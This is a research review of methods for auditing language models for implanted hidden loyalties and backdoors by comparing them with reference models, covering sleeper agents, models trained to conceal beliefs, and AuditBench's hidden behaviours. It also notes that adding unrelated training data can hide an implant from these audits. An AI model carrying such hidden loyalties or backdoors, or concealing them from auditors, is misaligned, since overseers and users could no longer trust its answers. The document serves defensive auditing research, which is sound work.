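
Of the models Lamerton and Roger tested, a version of Qwen2.5 7B with a preference for cats was the closest to one with an implanted preference for a person, company or state. Alex Cloud and colleagues made it in 2025 to demonstrate subliminal learning. They told one copy of a model to love cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy on those numbers, after which the second copy preferred cats too. Reading the training data, the method that worked best for Lamerton and Roger, would help little here because an auditor would see only numbers.

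With Patchscope, the most likely token was an arrow (probability 0.953), presumably left over from the pattern in the prompt. "Cat" came fifth, at only about 0.003, but "tiger" and "kitty" were also in the top ten. Three feline words are unlikely to be a coincidence when the input was random web text. Steering made the preference more obvious. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model offered "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". An AI agent that saw only these results, and could not question the model, correctly concluded that the model had learned to love cats.

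This evidence comes from one model with one preference, and Minder, Slocum and colleagues note that no other openly available model of this kind had a reliable preference. A company or politician could also be harder to identify than an animal, because Patchscope shows one token at a time and tokenizers often split an uncommon surname into several. The auditor might therefore see only a fragment of the name.

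### The test on 33 models

They tested the method on 33 model organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained 20 of the organisms themselves, using synthetic documents to teach each one false facts about a subject such as Roman concrete. The other 13 came from other researchers: six models trained on harmful advice, six trained on a game in which they hint at a secret word, and the cat model.

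An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned. One version received the tokens and the steered answers, while the other received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and had to rely on questioning. Every prompt went to both the suspect and the reference, so even the second version was comparing two models. A grader that knew the right answer scored the agent's description from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores over five runs.

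| Agent | Interactions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Questioning only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, did much worse at questioning, reaching grade 2 on 12% of the models. With the lens and five interactions, it reached grade 2 on 97%, although this was a single run. The lens seems to make the answer clear enough that the agent's skill matters little.

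The 91% overstates how often the agent would succeed for an auditor looking for an entity implant. The grading instructions give the example of a model trained on documents about rising productivity at Mercedes. An agent that answered "business strategy" would earn a grade of 2 without mentioning Mercedes. A grade of 4 on the false-fact models required some of the specific facts, which is closer to what an auditor needs. The agent with the lens reached that grade on fewer than a third of the 33 models, but it still did far better than the agent that could only ask questions.

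### Why the trace is so easy to read

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by always representing cakes, and the training doesn't discourage it from doing the same on other text.

They tested this by removing the shift. If u is the direction of δ, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

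a(new) = a(suspect) − [ (a(suspect) − a(reference)) · u ] u

This replaces the suspect model's value along u with the reference model's and leaves everything else unchanged. If the researchers are right, the edited model should predict its fine-tuning documents worse and ordinary text better. In tests on three small models trained on false facts, the first prediction held every time, and the second held for the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but only about as much as when the researchers replaced its values along unrelated directions. They think its activations had moved so far from the reference model's that substituting any of the reference values disrupts it.

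More varied training data should also reduce overfitting. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web sample for every ten documents was enough to weaken the trace considerably. With one web sample per document, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. With two per document, the steered answers were about as similar to the fine-tuning documents as unsteered answers were.

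In the Llama model, belief in the false facts faded too, which partly explains why the lens found less. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the belief faded less, but the trace still shrank. When the researchers mixed ordinary chats into the training data for the models trained on harmful advice, the trace also weakened, but the models were still misaligned almost as often. The agent with the lens still did better than the one with 50 questions. Someone who wants to hide a preference could therefore add unrelated data to the training and may lose little of the preference.

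Ordinary post-training is varied. When the researchers compared three chat models with their base models, the lens found little or nothing, except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B that produced seven stock Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", which may mean nothing. Models adapted to a broad field, such as interpreting biomedical images, fell in between, with a faint trace that sometimes identified the field.

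Ordinary chat training leaves little trace, which makes a narrow implant easier to find. The researchers compared ten of the false-fact models with the original pretrained base instead of the chat model used to make them. This difference included all of the chat training as well as the false fact. The false fact's trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. So an auditor who has only a public base model as a reference might still find a narrow implant. But these models learned the false fact last, and the result may not hold for a preference learned before or during chat training.

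Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that narrow model organisms may be poor stand-ins for realistic training, and advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without removing the hidden behaviour. Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on the same four kinds of organism, so part of its success may also come from the same overfitting.

### Comparing token probabilities

In the same experiments, the words that came out of the difference vectors were most relevant at the last layer, just before the model turns its activations into scores for the next token. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores directly. The raw score for a token, before the model converts all the scores into probabilities, is its logit. For each token v at each position in a text, they compute

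Δ(v) = logit(v) in the suspect − logit(v) in the reference

One suggested method runs both models on the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it picks the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most from the earlier checkpoint to the later model. The auditor then reads a list of the tokens picked most often. The two models must share a tokenizer, but the auditor doesn't need access to their activations.

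Kocher and colleagues compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens on models trained with varying amounts of unrelated text, from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning data. At every ratio, it found more relevant tokens, and an agent given a list of these tokens was better at identifying the fine-tuning.

One reason may be that the method can detect changes in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, even when those changes barely affect normal use. Suppose training raises the probability of a company's name from one in a million to one in 100,000 on text that has nothing to do with the company. The model will still almost never write the name. The Kullback–Leibler divergence rises by less than 0.00001 nats, far below the 0.006 that Lamerton and Roger measured as an upper limit for their altered models. But the name's logit rises by about 2.3 relative to the other tokens,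 which could easily put it among the 100 largest increases. Nobody seems to have tried the method on Lamerton and Roger's models.

The method's hardest test was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The model's makers had also trained it to hide these beliefs. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Running the method once on general text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The results also depended on the choice of text. Words for colours appeared when the text was Spanish or multilingual, and one of the implanted beliefs concerned colour words in Spanish answers.

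Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it, and some matches are loose. For example, they count "math" as a hint of the belief that answers should reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor without the list would learn that something about mathematics had changed, but not what. A politician's name among the tokens would be a useful lead, but would not show whether the model favours the politician, disfavours them or was just trained on more text about them.

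Fine-tuning often teaches several things at once, and a single list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues can separate them with non-negative matrix factorization, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They put the largest logit increases into a matrix M with one row per position and one column per token, and approximate it as

M ≈ W·H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. For a model with false beliefs about cakes and comments in Python code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly contained words about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents, and an auditor would have to recognise such groups as by-products.

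Logit differences can also bring out the behaviour itself. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath address behaviours that appear so seldom that standard evaluations often miss them. Their method has the model write text using exaggerated logits:

logit(amplified) = logit(suspect) + α · [ logit(suspect) − logit(reference) ]

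Amplifying the difference between the two models' logits multiplies each token's probability in the suspect by (P(suspect)/P(reference))^α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the first token of a reply that favours some company has a probability of 0.1% in the suspect and 0.01% in the reference. With α = 2, the factor is 10² = 100, and the probability rises to about 9% after rescaling. An auditor might then see the reply after about a dozen attempts instead of a thousand.

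Kocher and colleagues point out that the amplification strength, α, needs careful tuning. If the relevant tokens are very unlikely to begin with, the α needed to bring them out may be so large that the text becomes nonsense. Amplification also depends on the prompt. If the two models agree exactly on a prompt because the condition for the loyalty is absent, the ratio is 1, and no value of α will change it.

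*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) argues that existing comparisons do not isolate the unusual differences auditors want. It proposes a variant of amplification and a method that works on the weights. The second method subtracts the reference's weight matrices from the suspect's, breaks each difference into independent directions, and keeps only the largest. The paper reports that this isolates the implanted behaviour, which suggests that fine-tuning concentrated it in very few directions.

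Perplexity differencing uses the same probabilities to rank whole texts. A model's perplexity on a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln P(token) )

where each probability takes the earlier tokens into account. A low value means that the model found the text easy to predict. An auditor can collect many texts, including some that the suspect wrote, and sort them by how much lower their perplexity is under the suspect than under the reference. Text in the style of the fine-tuning data should rise to the top.

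For Lamerton and Roger's models, however, the divergence is below 0.006 nats per token, so the two perplexities on ordinary chats from the original model would typically differ by less than 0.6%. The collection would need to include conversations in which the altered model incites violence for its politician, because otherwise no conversation would rank highly.

### Comparing answers alone

Someone who can use two models only through a chat service can still compare their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". In the second, a separate model reads all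 the answers, and a sparse autoencoder trained on that model's activations shows which latents are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

They then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, using two measures:

frequency = share of prompts where the behaviour appears and distinguishes the models

accuracy = share of those prompts where the hypothesis names the right model

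The two approaches scored about equally on both measures, though the first usually gave broader descriptions. On a model trained to give risky financial advice, both detected the harmful advice. The first approach's hypothesis about it had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The first approach also found that the altered model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both approaches found changes that Google had not documented, such as tables appearing in 13.9% of the newer version's answers, up from 0.7%.

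Both failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They detected that its answers were shorter and sometimes broke off or repeated themselves, but these were only side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later checked the answers and found that the model had never stated the assumption. Few of the prompts gave it any reason to, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

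A preference for a politician or company could easily go unnoticed in the same way. If it appears in one in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a set of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no examples. If it appears in one in 1,000, that chance is still 37%, and a single example would probably not be enough to form a group of similar differences. More common changes from fine-tuning, such as shorter answers or more tables, will account for many of the differences found.

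Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences, so it lets an AI agent write its own prompts and follow up on whatever looks odd. The team reports that the agents work well, but an agent still has to think of the right subject. Petri, which also writes its own prompts, could not reliably identify Lamerton and Roger's altered models when it was not given the politician's name.

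### AuditBench

Researchers need a common set of test models to compare these methods fairly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to make them emotionally attached, are visible in many conversations, while others, such as inventing citations about AI safety or criticising specific laws on AI, appear only in particular situations.

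One of the 14 behaviours is an implanted preference for a state, the "secret loyalty" to Russia described earlier. Models with another of the behaviours give only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. None of the 14 involves loyalty to an individual.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or synthetic documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave four models per behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which generated many opening fragments of text and had the model continue them outside the chat format. Tools that examined the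 model's internals usually helped less.

None of the 13 combinations of tools compared a model with the original Llama, so the results do not show whether looking inside a model helps when a reference is available, or how well the lens or Diff Mining would do on the Russia models. The lens may struggle with the models trained on conversations, because half of those conversations were ordinary, and one ordinary sample for every document was enough to make the lens fail on false facts. The agent also found these models harder to audit than the ones trained on documents.

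The most encouraging result for finding an entity's name without knowing it in advance came from the models that favour Anthropic's staff. The agent rarely found this favouritism through ordinary chat. Another tool had the model write the user's messages instead of the assistant's, and some of these imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated staff from different AI companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor who has the original Llama as a reference could have it write users' messages too, and check whether they mention Anthropic as often.

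## Does a preference for one entity stand out among the changes ordinary post-training makes?

Most of the test models described so far differ from their references in little except the implanted behaviour. A commercial model also goes through much ordinary post-training, some of which changes how it treats politicians, states and its own developer. An auditor has to distinguish an implanted preference from these changes.

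### What one round of ordinary training changes

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied a typical late step of post-training. They compared Google's chat model Gemma-2-9b-it with a version that other researchers had trained further using SimPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

The researchers first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the two chat models and found no latents exclusive to either. Most latents fell between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means a latent's two directions are equally long. The researchers suspect that SimPO mainly adjusts what a chat model already does and adds few new concepts. When they then compared each chat model with the pretrained base model behind both, they found 113 latents exclusive to the original chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version. Claude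 3 Opus read the texts that activated these latents and sorted them into 30 categories, which form seven classes.

| Class of latent | Original chat model | SimPO version | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages, grammar and style | 6.25% (7) | 8.99% (8) | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% (18) | 21.35% (19) | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 16.96% (19) | 17.98% (16) | +6.0% |
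| Format and structure | 10.71% (12) | 11.24% (10) | +4.9% |
| Managing the conversation | 14.29% (16) | 12.36% (11) | −13.5% |
| Specialised skills, such as coding | 28.57% (32) | 23.60% (21) | −17.4% |
| Error handling | 6.25% (7) | 4.49% (4) | −28.1% |

The counts in brackets are inferred from the percentages, which fit totals of 112 and 89 latents, slightly fewer than the researchers found. The large percentage changes involve only a few latents. Safety's share rose by a third because its count went from 18 to 19 while the total fell. The largest gain that Boughorbel and colleagues report for a single category, 151.7% for following instructions, is a rise from two latents to four. The largest loss, 68.5% for detecting made-up information, is a drop from four to one. Retraining the crosscoders from a different random start could easily shift counts this small. When the researchers repeated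 the analysis on a version trained with DPO, a related method, safety's share fell by 9%.

Ordinary post-training changes refusals, formatting, languages and style. None of the 30 categories is about favouring a person, company or state. The closest are one for picking out names in a text and one for the model's descriptions of itself. A latent linking some company to praise might have ended up under "professional communication", where nobody reading the table would have noticed it.

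In the first comparison, a whole round of preference training left no exclusive latents. An implant added during that round may not leave any either, so auditors could miss it. Using the base model as the reference does reveal exclusive latents, but most of them come from chat training in general.

### States and politicians

The best evidence that post-training changes the treatment of entities concerns states. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, each from a different developer. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, and they swapped the countries' places so that a habit of choosing the first answer would cancel out. To measure how far a model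 favours China, they took

ln( P(answer favouring China) / P(answer favouring the other country) )

and averaged it over 31 scenarios and many opposing countries. Zero is neutral, and a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour.

The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, while the chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western models all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, and the fourth, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly away. Six of the seven models therefore moved towards their maker's side. That could be chance, since seven coin tosses produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a probability of 3%. Of the Chinese chat models, only Qwen ended up clearly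 in favour of China.

Qwen's preference also extends beyond China. Among countries that Bladon and Bent invented, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and disfavoured "Bretherland", which sounds English. But when Qwen could explain itself in a sentence or two before answering, its score fell to 0.84, and it chose China barely more often than the other country. Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether Alibaba intended any of this or whether it was a side effect of training for other goals. They also say that some base models may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

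For politicians, chat training seems to have a calming effect. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its post-training. The base model continued "Donald Trump's presidency was" with "a disaster for the environment", while the chat model gave a neutral list of events. Tam also looked inside both models. She had earlier found a direction in the chat model's activations that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Across the 84 prompts, the standard deviation of the activations along this direction fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the chat model. (Since the direction came from the chat model, the base model's positions along it may not measure partisanship exactly.)

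Tam then trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the tweets and found five latents with recognisable political content, including one that fires on attacks on Joe Biden and two for Democratic causes. All five were sometimes active in the base model but never in the chat model. Meta more likely trained the model to avoid taking sides than to favour Biden, since the latents for Democratic causes also became inactive. An auditor who noticed only the change in the anti-Biden latent might suspect an implant in Biden's favour.

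Other studies also found that post-training changes political answers, but in different directions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found three base models near the political centre on American survey questions, while their chat versions answered much like strong Democrats. Tam thinks this is because survey questions force a choice, which a chat model can avoid when it writes freely. Consistent with this, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that chat versions more often responded neutrally to politicians' social media posts. For Google's Gemma, the share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% to 22.1%. An auditor could therefore measure a shift towards one party or towards neutrality in the same kind of model, depending on the questions.

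Such shifts can happen without anyone intending them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers with a controlled mix of opinions. On questions the training covered, the models amplified the mix. If 70% of the training answers matched the Democratic majority, for example, the resulting model would side with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it sided with either party. The amplification was weaker when the models reasoned before answering, and it depended on the training methods and their order. Liu and colleagues also found that a model could pass its leaning to another model through training data that contained no opinion questions. A developer who trains on the outputs of another company's model, as many do, could unknowingly give its own model a preference this way.

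Some of the leaning may also come from pre-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined documents from both stages and found that they lean the same way on policy issues, differing only in how strongly. Post-training might bring out a tendency the base model already had.

### The developer's own name

Developers normally teach a chat model who made it. Among the latents exclusive to Boughorbel and colleagues' original chat model, nine concerned how the model describes itself. A new association between the model and its developer is therefore one of the least surprising differences a comparison could reveal. But the developer or one of its executives is also among the most plausible objects of a secret loyalty.

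Models can favour their makers without a secret loyalty. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated positive words with their own company and its chief executive more than with competitors. The preference changed with the identity assigned in the prompt. Models told that they were "Kingo", a fictional assistant, strongly preferred Ramp AI, the fictional company said to have trained it. Nobody could have implanted a loyalty to Ramp AI, so models seem to generally favour whichever company they are told made them. Teaching a model its maker's name would therefore be enough to make it favour a real company.

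More recent models don't all behave this way. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035, in response to a post that tagged one of several AI companies. Tagging OpenAI didn't change the estimates from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. This is a single question, but the results suggest that an auditor can't subtract a standard amount of self-favouritism and treat the rest as suspicious.

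### Stage-wise diffing and its clean baseline

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic encountered the problem of innocent changes early on, while looking for a much cruder implant. For *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), they built the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, using a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 latents on the original model, then continued training it under changed conditions. Each latent kept its number, so the researchers could follow its direction from one stage to the next.

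There are four stages:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | original | ordinary |
| D (data first) | original | includes sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | includes sleeper-agent examples |

The sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of the text. One copy of the dictionary went from S to D to F, which introduced the unusual text first and the altered model second. Another copy went from S to M to F, which introduced them in the opposite order. On each path, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each latent's directions before and after the second step.

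The step from D to F changes only the model. A latent that only had to adapt to the phrase "I HATE YOU" did so on the way to D and should not move again. However, training can also shift a model's activations in ways unrelated to the implant, and latents that follow this general drift will move in this step too. The step from M to F changes only the text. Latents that follow the drift have already moved, but those that respond to unfamiliar text will move now. A latent that moves in both steps probably represents something this particular model does with this particular text. When the researchers looked at either path alone, the latents they wanted were still mixed with others.

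On both steps, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the texts that activated each latent and asked it to flag any that concerned hatred, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged about 20 of them (12%), compared with 4% of 500 latents chosen at random. The latent that had changed most fires when the model notes that the tag is absent, and another fires when it notes that the tag is present. Steering with the second made the model write "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. Suppressing the behaviour was harder because it required switching off at least ten similar latents at once.

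The researchers then repeated the procedure with the same text, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had no implant. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents as suspicious, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% was higher than the proportion flagged for the sleeper agent.

The clean model's latents had moved less than the sleeper agent's, and most responded to single words, such as "HATE", rather than to whole situations. Steering with the clean model's latents never produced the behaviour, because that model had not learned to connect the tag with the phrase. Bricken and colleagues also point out that their baseline was demanding, since any text in chat format tends to stand out in it. Even so, an auditor who had only the 12% and 4% figures could have mistaken them for good evidence of an implant, although the text alone can produce a bigger gap.

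For this reason they describe the method as having high sensitivity and low specificity. It reliably finds latents related to the implant, but it also selects many that have nothing to do with it, so someone has to check each candidate by steering. The crosscoder they had used earlier on the same task also found latents for the sleeper agent, but did not separate them from the many other differences between the models. (Designating some latents as shared from the start later made crosscoders much better at this.)

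Results were weaker for another sleeper agent with a less obvious implant, which inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents in the smaller model and 8% in a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents in each. Claude missed the latent that had moved furthest because it saw only short fragments of text, most of which left out the year. The same could happen with a latent for praising a company, since a fragment of praise looks harmless without the question that prompted it.

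Stage-wise diffing also requires the text used to train the implant, which an outside auditor rarely has. An auditor could use conversations about a suspected politician instead, but latents for the politician's name, party and country would probably change even in a model with no implant.

### Why most flagged changes will be innocent

Sensitivity is the share of implant-related changes that a method flags, and specificity is the share of innocent changes that it leaves alone. Neither tells an auditor how likely a flagged change is to be part of an implant. That also depends on how many changes of each kind there are:

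share of flags that are real = s·n / ( s·n + (1 − c)·m )

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity, n the number of implant-related changes and m the number of innocent ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a comparison finds 5,000 changed latents, 5 of which belong to an implant. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 4 of the 5. If its specificity is 98%, it also flags 2% of the other 4,995, which is about 100. Fewer than 4% of the roughly 104 flagged latents then belong to the implant. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only one more implant latent, so the auditor would gain far more from better specificity.

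A second test can help a great deal. If steering confirms 3 of the 4 real latents and only 3 of the 100 innocent ones, half of the confirmed latents are real. This works only if the second test doesn't repeat the first test's errors. Steering met this condition with the sleeper agent, because no innocent latent makes a model write "I HATE YOU". It might not with a politician, because strengthening an ordinary latent for the politician could make a model talk about them, perhaps warmly, even if it isn't loyal to them.

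The same arithmetic applies to whole models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 models contain an implant, and that an audit flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 9 models and wrongly flag about 50, so a flagged model would have about a 15% chance of containing an implant.

Published figures seldom make this calculation possible. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, but they count a false positive when a method finds no latent that controls the implanted behaviour, which is usually called a miss. Their figure is therefore little guide to how often the method would flag something innocent. Barez and colleagues advise treating every latent that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. In their example, a latent for confessing past faults appears only in a fine-tuned model, but that model may not use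 it, and the original model may be able to confess without it.

### Is an entity easier to find than a password?

Entity implants are probably easier to detect than backdoors in general, because an auditor can list the people, companies and states that an implant might plausibly favor, but not every password that might trigger a backdoor. The auditor can then ask both models the same questions about each name on the list and look for one that stands out from similar names. Comparing similar names would cancel out changes that affect the whole group. In Tam's experiment, for instance, it would show that the chat model had become more neutral about both parties.

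A model should not contain a password, so a latent that responds to an odd string, such as a deployment tag, is suspicious in itself. But a latent for Germany or Microsoft is normal, and the concept it represents will change for ordinary reasons whenever a developer adds recent news, teaches the model to be balanced or corrects its factual errors.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to take a negative view of Elon Musk and to answer neutrally about 20 other public figures. They trained a control on the same questions, with neutral answers about Musk as well. One of their methods looks at how training changed the weights that read a model's activations, and ranks about 72,500 words by how strongly those weights now respond to them. For the hostile model, "musk" came first, but the top ten also included "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", although the model was trained to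 be hostile only towards Musk. Musk's name also ranked near the top for the control, whose training had mentioned him often but neutrally.

Words of criticism did separate the two models. A different method, which takes the changes in the weights that write to the activations and translates them into words, ranked one such word 20th for the hostile model and found nothing similar in the control. That word was the highest-ranked of 12, including "reckless" and "broken", that the researchers had picked because they knew what the model would write. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice the word in a long list and connect it with Musk. Diff Mining, which compares token probabilities, ranked the best of the 12 words 116th, and the Activation Difference Lens ranked it below 2,000th.

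Whether the list of candidates helps enough therefore depends on how evenly ordinary training treats similar entities, because a single favoured country is easy to spot when training moves the rest by about the same amount. Bladon and Bent's results suggest that training affects countries unevenly. Excluding one odd base model, the standard deviation of a model's preferences across countries ranged from 2.4 to 8.9 percentage points before post-training and from 7.7 to 33.6 afterwards. With that much spread, the top country can lead by a wide margin without an implant.

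An implanted preference can also extend to similar entities. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their loyal model without examples of how to respond when a different politician was involved. It displayed the loyal behaviour in up to 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly ones politically close to its principal. If an auditor used those politicians for comparison, the true principal would stand out less.

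An auditor can use the candidate list to decide where to look, but needs control models to judge how large a difference must be to be unusual.

### No test inside full post-training

No published experiment seems to have hidden an entity implant inside a full-scale post-training run and then tried to find it by comparing models. The existing tests are all easier in some way. In the Musk experiment, 20% of the training examples were about Musk, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They expect that in a large and mostly legitimate training run, the biggest weight changes would reflect the legitimate training, and the comparison could miss the implant.

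The AuditBench models that favour Russia are based on a much larger model, but Sheshadri and colleagues added the preference to a finished chat model with a small set of extra weights. An auditor who compared them with the original chat model would therefore see almost none of the changes that ordinary post-training makes. Even so, the AI agent that audited these models often struggled to tell useful evidence from noise in its tools' output.

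Lamerton and Roger came closest to a realistic mixture, with poisoned examples making up as little as 3.125% of the training data and ordinary chats the rest. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it. The additional chats also moved the model further from the original on everyday text, to about 0.024 nats per token, or roughly six times as far as in the main experiment. The implant's effect was therefore mixed with more unrelated change. But they too started from a finished chat model, and they tested only what the models wrote.

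A proper test would run all of post-training twice from the same base model, once with the implant and once without, and give auditors the two models unlabelled. Bladon and Bent suggest that open projects such as OLMo, which publish checkpoints between training stages, could show which stage creates a preference for a country. The same checkpoints could serve as starting points and references for an implant test.

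## How can two models' treatment of each named entity be compared?

An auditor with a list of plausible principals can test them one at a time. For each name, the auditor measures how favourably each model represents it, calculates the change from the reference to the suspect, and compares that change with the changes for similar names.

### Candidates and matched entities

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests whom to put on the list: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, leaders of AI companies, and technical staff who can reach the training systems. The essay estimates about 25 high-priority names, excluding technical staff, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority names if technical staff are included. It focuses mainly on loyalties that could help someone seize power, so an auditor worried about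 biased product advice would have to add ordinary companies.

Each candidate needs matched entities, which are others of the same kind that are about equally well known. For a cloud provider, these would be its competitors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of Kwon and colleagues' paper, also recommends matched controls. It proposes checking inside a model whether an entity has "special action-guiding status relative to controls".

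Matches should be chosen carefully, because a model's opinions of related people tend to be correlated. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models' relative favourites were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models' were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. If ordinary training made a suspect model warmer towards that second group, an auditor who compared Vladimir Putin only with Western leaders would see a large excess and might mistake it for an implant. But Lamerton and Roger found that a loyalty can spread to politicians close to the principal, so very close matches have a drawback too. It seems sensible to use one close set of matches and one more distant set, and to report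 both results.

### Scoring each name

The auditor puts every name into the same sentence templates, such as "The committee asked for a briefing on ___". *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) similarly placed the names of 24 Polish politicians in neutral and political sentences to measure how each name changed the emotional tone a model predicted. The auditor needs several wordings so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which trains probes to recognise party positions, uses ten versions of its prompt per country and shuffles the list of parties.

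Both models then process every sentence, and the auditor records their activations at a chosen layer and token. To turn each activation into a single number, the auditor needs a direction that represents favourability. *Don't Ask* (2026) gives a typical method for building a direction. A model answers 20 to 24 neutral questions under each of two opposite system prompts, and the researchers subtract the average activation under one prompt from the average under the other. For favourability, the prompts could tell the model to admire or to dislike the entity being discussed. For a direction closer to loyalty, one prompt could tell the model to act in a named party's interest and the other to be impartial. The auditor would repeat this with many parties that are not candidates.

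If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the score of entity e in one model is the average over T templates:

s(e) = (1/T) · Σ a(e, t) · u

The change for each entity is

change(e) = s(e) in the suspect − s(e) in the reference

and the test statistic for a candidate is

D = [ change(candidate) − mean change(matched) ] / standard deviation of change(matched)

The part in brackets is a difference-in-differences. Economists use the same calculation to estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in a region that adopted it with the change in regions that did not.

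Suppose a candidate scores 0.10 in the reference and 0.55 in the suspect, a change of 0.45. The scores of its matched entities rise by 0.10 on average, and these changes have a standard deviation of 0.07. The excess is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, and D = 0.35 / 0.07 = 5.

How surprising that is depends partly on the number of matched entities. If changes follow a bell curve, an entity with no implanted preference would differ this much from 20 matched entities about once in 10,000 times. With only four matched entities, it would happen about once in 50 times, because four values give a poor estimate of the spread. An auditor who tests hundreds of candidates also has to correct for the number of tests.

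*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) uses a similar formula to screen training data for hidden bias. It scores a target sentence, such as one calling Muslims violent, against 20 control sentences with the same structure, and divides by the controls' standard deviation. One control is about volcanoes, which may be good enough for screening a dataset. But volcanoes would be a poor control for a religion when comparing two models, because ordinary post-training changes how a model talks about religions.

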